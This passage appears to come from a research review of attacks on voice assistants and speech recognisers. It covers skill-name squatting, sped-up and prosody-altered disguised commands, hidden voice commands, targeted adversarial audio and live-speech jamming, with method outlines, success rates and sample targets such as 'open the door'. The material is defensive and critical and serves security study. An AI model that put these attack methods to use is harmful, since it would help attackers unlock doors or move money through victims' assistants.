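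One of the longer names was "me a dog fact", which competed with the popular "dog fact". The researchers argue that such an odd name makes sense only as a way to intercept "tell me a dog fact". A user who says this means "tell me" as the instruction and "dog fact" as the name, but the competing skill's name starts at "me". The developer may only have wanted to let people open the skill with an ordinary sentence, but the effect on users of "dog fact" would be the same.

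*SkillVet* (Edu, Ferrer-Aran et al., 2021) collected skills from 11 of Amazon's national stores in July 2020. "Cat facts" was the most common invocation name in the English-language stores, with 171 uses. The study measured the similarity of two names by their edit distance, divided by the number of phonemes in the longer name.

| Store | Names compared | Another name within 0.1 | Another name within 0.2 |
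|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 43,410 | 3,830 | 11,929 |
| United Kingdom | 21,950 | 1,714 | 5,321 |
| India | 21,389 | 3,048 | 6,699 |
| Canada | 19,209 | 1,514 | 4,836 |

Elsewhere in the paper, Edu and colleagues give the American figures as 3,215 and 7,332, and they do not explain the discrepancy. Most of the closest pairs were a singular and a plural, such as "panda fact" and "panda facts". Others, such as "sweet facts" and "wheat facts", differed by a consonant. The counts measure the opportunity for confusion and are weak evidence of anybody's intentions.

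Some developers seemed to compete for attention more crudely, by publishing several skills under the same invocation name. Edu and colleagues found 968 skills that shared an invocation name and developer with another skill in the same store, including six copies of "Africa Facts" from one person in Britain. Several copies might improve the odds that Alexa would pick one of them.

For their own search, Lentzsch and colleagues started with 338 pairs of very similar names and removed those that sounded different, such as "github stats" and "github status". That left 85 pairs: 32 with homophones or near-homophones, 29 with different spellings, 18 with different punctuation and 6 with different spacing. Only the last six involve a word boundary. Several pairs came from a single developer, who probably registered both names, such as "Sat Sri Akaal" and "Sat Shri Akaal", to be found more often.

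Lentzsch and colleagues found no systematic squatting, but their result applies mainly to sound-alike names. They considered only pairs with an average similarity of at least 0.96, and an extra word would almost certainly push a pair below that. The *SkillVet* counts have the same gap. "Sleep sounds" has nine phonemes and "please" adds four, so the distance between "sleep sounds" and "sleep sounds please" is 4/13, or 0.31, well outside both studies' limits. "The sleep sounds" adds only two phonemes and would fall within *SkillVet*'s limit of 0.2. Adding words is the more reliable of the two attacks, and finding it requires checking whether one name contains another, as Zhang and colleagues did in 2017, before both surveys.

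### Slips of the tongue

The user can also make the error. *SkillFence* (Hooda, Wallace and colleagues, 2022) summarises a 2019 attack that relies on common slips of speech. Somebody who wants "the true bank skill" might ask for "the truth bank skill", perhaps without noticing. An attacker who can predict likely slips can register the misspoken names in advance. The researchers behind the attack built a tool, LipFuzzer, to find such variations automatically.

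Better speech recognition would not prevent this, since a perfect recogniser would correctly write "truth bank". The speaker's slip adds a "th" to the end of "true" and leaves the word boundary where it was. The singular and plural pairs in Amazon's stores look like natural targets for the same method, because people easily forget whether a skill is called "panda fact" or "panda facts".

### Using a person's other accounts

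Refusing any name that resembles an existing one could limit voice squatting, but it would reward whoever registers first. Hooda and colleagues point out that a stranger could register a well-known company's name and then ask the company for money. Reviewers can also make mistakes. When the researchers submitted a skill called "phit bit", an exact oronym of the fitness service Fitbit, Amazon's staff at first rejected it as not working because their test request had opened the real Fitbit. On a later attempt the request opened "phit bit", and they approved it. The researchers never released the skill to the public.

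Their defence, SkillFence, is a browser extension that tries to identify the companies a user already deals with from their browsing history and list of Android apps. Someone who regularly visits Fitbit's website almost certainly means Fitbit when asking for a skill with a similar-sounding name. Because an attacker can copy a company's name and web addresses into a skill's description, SkillFence accepts a skill as genuine only if the company's website links back to that skill's page in Amazon's store. It then enables the genuine skill on the user's Alexa account and disables the ones with similar names.

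This works because Alexa gives priority to skills that the user has enabled. In one test, the researchers chose pairs of existing skills with similar names and used a synthetic voice to ask for one skill from each pair. With both skills in their normal state, Alexa opened a wrong skill in 30 of 106 attempts. After the researchers enabled the right skill and disabled the one with the most similar name, Alexa never opened a wrong skill, but it opened nothing in 10 attempts.

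SkillFence disables one of two skills if their names are too similar. It measures similarity as a distance, and a higher limit on that distance blocks more squatters but also more skills that the user may want later. Using data from 116 Alexa owners, Hooda and colleagues set the limit at 400 on their own scale, because they saw no confusion between names further apart. They report that every squatting example in earlier research falls within this limit.

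At this setting, they report that SkillFence secures 90.83 per cent of the skills a user will need, with a false acceptance rate of 19.83 per cent. SkillFence wrongly disabled the other 9.17 per cent of needed skills, and all the rest count as secured, which can include skills that it left alone and that are available but no safer than before. The false acceptance rate is the share of potential squatters that SkillFence failed to disable. A potential squatter was any skill that the user did not use and whose name was close to that of a skill they did use. Most were probably innocent, so the rate does not mean that one attack in five would succeed.

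A more direct test was to ask Alexa for the skills these people used. With SkillFence set up, Alexa opened the correct skill 251 times, up from 194, and a wrong one 6 times, down from 23. Four of the remaining errors occurred because a company's website did not link to its skill, and two because the user had no matching history.

Missing links would be a bigger problem in practice. The researchers looked for links for 3,659 skills that connect to a user's account with another company, and found them for 474. Of the 162 skills participants used, 72 had no link, so the researchers checked these by hand and added them to the list before running the tests. The first setup also took about an hour, mostly because the extension had to work slowly enough not to trigger Amazon's defences against bots. Users had to let a program read their browsing history, though Hooda and colleagues designed it to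 do the matching on the user's computer.

### Requests without a name

An assistant doesn't need to work out where a name ends if it chooses a service from the request itself. Google Assistant already did this in 2018, when "will it rain tomorrow" was enough to open a weather skill, and Alexa did it for some types of skill. If users don't say a name, an attacker gains nothing by registering a longer one, but could still compete by claiming to handle the same requests.

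None of the squatting experiments covers Alexa+ or Google's Gemini, so they don't show how these assistants choose between outside services or whether a spoken invocation name still determines the choice. An assistant built on a large language model ought to treat "please" as a courtesy, but a new experiment would be needed to test whether it still does so after someone registers a voice app called "Capital One Please".

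## Attacks that change timing, intonation or background noise

An attacker who makes a recording can choose its speed, intonation and background sound. Speed and intonation affect the cues that separate words, so ambiguous boundaries could help an attack that changes them. An attacker who adds sound may not need ambiguity, because someone with full knowledge of a recogniser can make it transcribe a sentence this way that sounds nothing like the recording.

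### Commands at double speed

Google Assistant transcribed "Open the door", spoken very fast, as "Oh panda our". *CommanderGabble* (Zhang, Yang and Fang, 2021) uses this error to introduce an attack based on rapid speech. In the table, æ stands for the vowel of "cat", ð for the "th" of "the", ɔː for the vowel of "door" and aʊ for the vowel of "now".

| Phrase | | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
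| "open the door" | oʊ | p | ə | n | ð | ə | d | ɔː | r |
| "oh panda our" | oʊ | p | æ | n | d | ə | – | aʊ | ər |

Only four of the nine phonemes were unchanged. The Assistant also split "open" after its first vowel and joined the rest to "the", which produced "panda".

The researchers sort such errors into dropped phonemes, replaced phonemes and merged syllables. They say syllables merge because a recogniser can't distinguish the silence between fast words from the silence inside them. That is probably only part of the reason, because speakers seldom pause between words at normal speed either. Fast speech also shortens syllables and changes how people pronounce them, so it may remove juncture cues that would have marked the end of "open".

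The attack uses a program to find a meaningless phrase that a recogniser will transcribe as a command when a synthetic voice reads it at two to three times normal speed. In the paper's example, "old pan do our" becomes "open door". The program breaks the command into syllables and swaps in similar-sounding words. If no word fits, it changes the vowel, because people rely on vowels more than consonants to understand speech. It keeps a phrase only if the recogniser returns the command and human listeners don't recognise the command in it.

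Many of the resulting phrases contain more pieces than the command. "Alexa" became "A leh sa", and "camera" became "cam murr". The recogniser had to join these pieces to produce the right words, so the attacker seems to have planned a boundary error, though some of the boundaries may exist only in the spelling. A synthetic voice that reads "cam murr" at double speed may pause no more between the two pieces than it would within "camera".

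The researchers tested 100 common commands as audio files on transcription services from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft, and the program found a disguise for 96 of them. On average, the services transcribed 90 per cent of the altered recordings as the intended command, but only 28 per cent of the recordings in which the voice read the real command at the same speed. This comparison favours the attack, because the program had searched for phrases and speeds that worked, while the voice read each real command at the speed chosen for its disguised version.

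The attack also worked when played aloud. The next table gives the success rates for six commands in each setting, with ten attempts per command.

| Setting | Alexa | Google Assistant | Microsoft's Cortana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 95% | 97% | 93% |
| Video meeting | 92% | 93% | 90% |
| Car with the engine running | 70% | 75% | 54% |

(The last figure covers five commands, because Cortana had no function for "cancel route".) "Unlock the door" worked seven times out of ten on Alexa and eight out of ten on each of the others. These rates are far higher than that of Bispham, who got four of 35 distorted commands to work through loudspeakers. Much of the difference is probably because Bispham chose her syllables by testing audio files, while Zhang, Yang and Fang chose theirs for this test by playing them aloud.

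In the meeting and the car, the longest commands did better than the one-word commands, though at home the one-word commands never failed. The researchers think the extra words gave the language model more context, which fits Bispham's argument that a preference for likely wording can help an attacker.

In a listening test, 28 volunteers fluent in English heard altered recordings and real commands at the same speeds. Their word and phoneme error rates were both above 50 per cent for every altered recording, and the paper concludes from this that nobody understood any of them. However, the program had used the same 50 per cent limit to decide which phrases to keep, so the selection partly determined the result. A listener could also get nearly half the phonemes right and still count as not understanding, and someone who caught only "door" might be worried enough to check the lock. The test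 does show that the alterations made commands harder to understand than speed alone did, since the volunteers made more errors with each altered recording than with the real command played equally fast.

Different companies' recognisers tend to transcribe very fast speech differently, so the researchers designed a defence that uses these differences. The assistant sends each command to a second recogniser and refuses to act if the two transcripts differ. One extra recogniser detected 98.3 per cent of the altered recordings on average, and two detected all of them. There were no false alarms for legitimate commands at up to 1.9 times normal speed, but a synthetic voice had read those commands too. Real accents and noisy rooms would make the transcripts differ more often, so the assistant would refuse some genuine requests. An attacker who knew about the check could also search for phrases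 that fool both recognisers.

The study does not count how often a word boundary moved. Its phrases usually change vowels as well, so the success rates can't show how much the attack depended on boundaries. A fairer test of the boundary alone would be to speed up exact oronyms, such as "a name" and "an aim", and measure whether recognisers confuse them more often than at normal speed.

### A different tone of voice

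Yu, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *SMACK*, tried to keep the words clear and change only the prosody, which is the melody and rhythm of speech. It includes pitch, loudness and the length of syllables. The listener is supposed to hear a natural voice saying a harmless sentence while the recogniser writes down the attacker's sentence, which makes this a form of what Bispham calls missense. The researchers express the goal as two conditions:

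ASR(x*) = t and H(x*) = H(x₀)

- x₀ is the original recording and x* is the altered one.
- t is the sentence that the attacker wants.
- ASR(x*) is the recogniser's transcript of the altered recording.
- H(x₀) and H(x*) are what a person hears in each recording.

A neural network recreates the original recording with different prosody. A search program then tries many versions and favours those that bring the transcript closer to the target without making the voice sound unnatural. The attack is black-box because it needs only the recogniser's transcripts.

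The program has to compare sound as well as spelling to tell whether a transcript is getting closer. "Back" and "ok" are both two edits away from "book", but "back" sounds much more like it. The program therefore also uses a phonetic distance, which counts a swap between similar sounds as a smaller change. Schönherr and colleagues used a similar measure to find accidental triggers.

Yu and colleagues took 500 recordings and gave each one five target sentences. The attack succeeded 84.9 per cent of the time on average across five recognisers, from 79.7 per cent on the older CMU Sphinx to 90.6 per cent on the Chinese company iFlytek's system. Google's and Microsoft's services were in between. An average success took 1,157 requests to the recogniser. The researchers also tried six commands that could do harm:

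| Target command | Success rate |
|---|---|
| "open the door" | 100% |
| "airplane mode on" | 93.3% |
| "turn on wireless hot spot" | 93.3% |
| "turn off the light" | 86.7% |
| "make a credit card payment" | 80.0% |
| "transfer evil a thousand dollars" | 73.3% |

Changing the prosody could plausibly move a word boundary, because people find boundaries partly by syllable length and rhythm. But the main test did little to encourage boundary errors. The researchers made the targets by replacing some or all of the words in a sentence with others of the same grammatical type, such as one noun with another, so most targets probably had as many words as the original.

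The attack usually worked more often when the two sentences shared more phonemes in the same order, especially stressed ones, so a near oronym should be an easier target than an unrelated phrase. The researchers also got "Like who" transcribed as "What's wrong", though they note that the two phrases have no similar phonemes. Both have two one-syllable words, so the sounds changed but the word boundary stayed where it was.

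The success rate fell when the sound had to cross a room, to 56.8 per cent at half a metre and 30.4 per cent at two metres. These figures seem to include attacks on both speech recognition and speaker identification. The equipment may account for some of the drop, since recognisers correctly transcribed only 56.7 per cent of ordinary speech clips played from two metres.

In the listening test, 168 people transcribed 12 clips and rated how natural each sounded on a scale from 1 to 5. Four clips were originals, four were made with SMACK, and four were made with an earlier method that adds noise to a recording.

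| Recording | Listeners' word error rate | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.15% | 3.77 |
| Changed prosody | 4.68% | 3.58 |
| Added noise | 18.8% | 1.89 |

Listeners evidently heard the original words in most of SMACK's recordings and found the voice almost as natural as unaltered speech. However, the test used only four clips of each kind, and the listeners didn't hear a voice assistant respond, which might have made them suspicious.

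SMACK was also hard to detect automatically. The researchers tried a published detector that looks for inconsistencies between parts of a recording. It scored 0.92 for recordings with added noise and 0.534 for those with altered prosody, where 1 is perfect detection and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

### Commands that sounded like noise

Earlier attackers tried to make the command itself impossible to understand. The 2015 paper by Vaidya and colleagues that mentioned "cocaine noodles" was mainly about this. Nicholas Carlini, Vaidya and several others developed the idea further in *Hidden Voice Commands* (2016).

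The attacks in both papers work because a recogniser's features leave out some of the information that people use. An attacker can therefore remove much of what people need to understand speech and still keep the features the recogniser uses.

*Can you hear me now?* (Lepori and Firestone, 2020) describes the more effective of the two methods in the 2016 paper, in which software strips out the features of a spoken command that the recogniser doesn't use, then makes each phoneme last for as few frames as possible. This was a white-box attack, meaning that the attackers needed to know how the recogniser worked. It targeted CMU Sphinx, a traditional system based on hidden Markov models.

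A hidden command of this kind doesn't need an ambiguous word boundary. The recogniser correctly transcribes the words that the original voice said and the boundaries between them, and only the human listener makes a mistake. Skill squatting is the reverse, because the user says a name clearly and the recogniser gets it wrong.

Shortening the phonemes should still make boundaries harder for people to find, because it removes differences in syllable length. Carlini and colleagues reported that none of the people they asked to transcribe the white-box recordings could recover the command, and that listeners didn't believe the sound was speech.

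### What listeners could still hear

Lepori and Firestone, perception researchers at Johns Hopkins University, doubted that people heard so little. Writing down a whole sentence is a demanding test, and someone who fails it may still understand part of the message, or know only that a machine is speaking. Either could be enough for them to stop an attack.

They used code from Carlini to disguise familiar phrases, such as "laughter is the best medicine", with the same white-box method. They then recruited 100 people for each of five online experiments. On average, 77 passed checks on their attention and sound quality. Listeners chose between two answers in every experiment, so guessing would be correct 50 per cent of the time.

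| Task | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Choose which of two clips is speech, when one is the other played backwards | 70.6% |
| Decide whether a single clip is speech | 62.2% |
| Choose the missing last word of a phrase | 67.6% |
| The same, seeing the choices only after hearing the clip once | 69.8% |
| Choose the answer to a spoken sum, such as "six minus two" | 64.6% |

A backwards clip has the same loudness and frequencies as the original, so listeners could not use either to pick out the speech. They might have picked it out by its rhythm, without recognising any words. The missing-word tasks required them to recognise some words, although "crying" alone would be enough to suggest "milk" as the end of "It is no use crying over spilled".

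Lepori and Firestone meant the sums to be solvable only by listeners who understood every word, but someone who caught only "minus" could still have guessed that the smaller answer was more likely. They therefore looked separately at the problems where that guess would be wrong. Accuracy on those was 67.8 per cent, which suggests that people had understood the numbers.

These results refute the claim that the recordings were meaningless to people, but they don't show that people understood most of them. If listeners either knew the answer or guessed at random, an accuracy of 64.6 per cent on the sums would mean they knew the answer about 29 per cent of the time.

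The conditions also helped the listeners. The instructions told them that a robot had hidden English messages in the sound, and they could replay the clips. The missing-word tasks used the 20 phrases, out of 54, that people had most often classified correctly in an earlier experiment. Someone who overheard an attack while cooking dinner would have none of these advantages. On the other hand, there are relatively few commands that an attacker would want to give a phone or smart speaker, and people can recognise distorted speech more easily when they know what to expect.

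The same criticism applies to the listening tests for fast commands and for Bispham's nonsense syllables. Listeners in both tests reported what they had heard without being given a choice of answers, so the tests may have underestimated how many people would notice an attack.

### From similar sentences to any sentence

Another group of attacks adds a faint sound to ordinary speech or music to change the transcript. Houdini, a method published in 2017, could steer a recogniser towards a chosen sentence only if that sentence sounded similar to the original, so an attacker would still have had good reason to look for a near oronym.

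Carlini and David Wagner removed the limit in 2018. They attacked DeepSpeech, an end-to-end recogniser trained with connectionist temporal classification (CTC), and had a copy of its network. Their method looks for an added sound that minimises:

‖δ‖² + c × ℓ(x + δ, t)

- x is the original recording and δ (delta) is the added sound.
- ‖δ‖² is the energy of the added sound, which the attacker wants to keep low.
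- t is the target sentence.
- ℓ is the CTC loss, or −log P(t | x + δ). It gets smaller as the network finds the target more probable.
- c sets the importance of reaching the target relative to keeping the sound quiet.

The attacker uses the network to find small changes that reduce ℓ and makes many of them. The first term penalizes making the sound louder than necessary.

Suppose that someone has said "recognize speech", and an attacker considers two targets. These probabilities are invented:

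| Target | Probability before the attack | Loss before the attack | Loss at 90% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "wreck a nice beach" | 22% | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| "open the door" | 1 in 10³⁰ | 69 | 0.1 |

The near oronym makes the attack much easier, but an attacker with a copy of the network doesn't need it, because the added sound can supply the evidence that the recording lacks. A target that doesn't resemble the original may need a louder δ or a longer search. The attacker doesn't have to treat word boundaries separately, because a space is one of the symbols in t and the search produces spaces along with letters.

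Carlini and Wagner reported that they could make DeepSpeech transcribe any sentence they chose. This was a much stronger result than finding a few phrases that a recogniser confuses, but they needed access to the network and had to give it the audio file directly. Zhang, Yang and Fang note that these early recordings stopped working when played through a loudspeaker.

In Yu and colleagues' listening test, people got 18.8 per cent of the words wrong in recordings with noise added by Carlini and Wagner's method. At that error rate, people could still follow the original sentence. Most would notice that the recording sounded bad but would not know what the recogniser had written.

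An attacker without a copy of the target's network might build the recording on another recogniser and hope that it also works on the target. *Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research suggesting that this usually fails when the aim is to produce a particular sentence. SMACK reached its targets on commercial services without a copy of their networks, but it did so more often when the original and target sentences shared phonemes, so resemblance can still be useful against a commercial assistant.

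### Interfering with live speech

The methods described so far prepare a recording in advance. Disrupting speech recognition during a live conversation leaves less time, because the speaker will have moved on by the time the added sound is ready. *Real-Time Neural Voice Camouflage* (Chiquier, Mao and Vondrick, 2021) addresses this by predicting what sound will work a moment later. The method is meant to protect people from automatic eavesdropping without disturbing their conversation.

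Xie and colleagues add a language model to this idea in an attack called Semantic Gambit. The attack transcribes the first one to four seconds of a sentence, and Meta's Llama 3 8B predicts the next few words. Another network uses the sound so far, the transcript and the prediction to create three seconds of noise to play over the speech that follows. The noise has a hundredth of the speech's energy.

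The main model attacked was Wav2Vec 2.0, a recogniser trained with CTC. At its most effective, the attack raised the model's word error rate from 2.05 to 35.63 per cent. The attack is untargeted, meaning it tries to cause as many errors as possible without choosing which words replace the real ones. It therefore does not need an oronym, though some of the errors it causes may involve misplaced word boundaries.

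The best result was for noise assumed to be ready as soon as the attacker stopped listening, but the system needed 0.6 seconds on average to produce it. The researchers also tested delays of half a second and one second, which changed the results considerably. The table shows word error rates averaged over the four listening times.

| Delay | Language model's prediction | Same network without any text | Transcript of the coming words | Chiquier and colleagues' method, rebuilt |
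|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9% | 15.6% | 17.9% | 6.1% |
| 0.5 seconds | 19.2% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 5.0% |
| 1 second | 17.0% | 14.2% | 18.1% | 6.4% |

With no delay, adding text raises the error rate by about 12 percentage points. With a realistic delay, the benefit shrinks to 2 or 3 points. In one case, with one second of listening and a half-second delay, the network did better without the text.

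For the fourth column, the researchers replaced the prediction with the recogniser's own transcript of the words that the noise would cover. An attacker could not have this transcript in a live conversation, yet without a delay it helped less than the language model's guess. Xie and colleagues conclude that the prediction doesn't have to match what the speaker says. This weakens the intuitive explanation that the attacker benefits from knowing the next words, and makes it hard to tell why the prediction helps.

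The noise worked less well on other recognisers. Noise made for Wav2Vec 2.0 raised the error rate of HuBERT, a similar system, to about 19 per cent. It had little effect on Whisper-small, a version of OpenAI's encoder-decoder recogniser, whose error rate stayed within about 1.5 percentage points of its usual 4 per cent.

Xie and colleagues suggest that Whisper may be resistant because it was trained on far more transcribed speech, it processes sound differently, and its decoder can use the surrounding words to correct a damaged part. Bispham and colleagues argued that a bias toward probable wording can turn nonsense into a command. If the decoder explanation is right, the same bias can also restore a sentence that noise has damaged. *Black Box Universal Adversarial Attack* (2025), which looked for a single added sound that would disrupt many different recordings, also found Whisper more robust.

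Semantic Gambit has not been shown to work when the audio is played aloud in a room. Xie and colleagues tested it on public recognisers using stored recordings, without having people listen to the results. They leave both playback in a room and defenders who adapt to the attack for later research.

*GhostPrefix* describes an attack on live speech in which the attacker plays a sound lasting about a second, once, before the victim speaks. The same sound can work with different speech, without precise timing or knowledge of what the victim will say. The paper reports that such a sound can replace the transcript with a sentence the attacker chooses, and that the method worked on 13 recognisers from four families. If other researchers can reproduce this on commercial assistants, attackers will have much less reason to look for phrases that sound alike.
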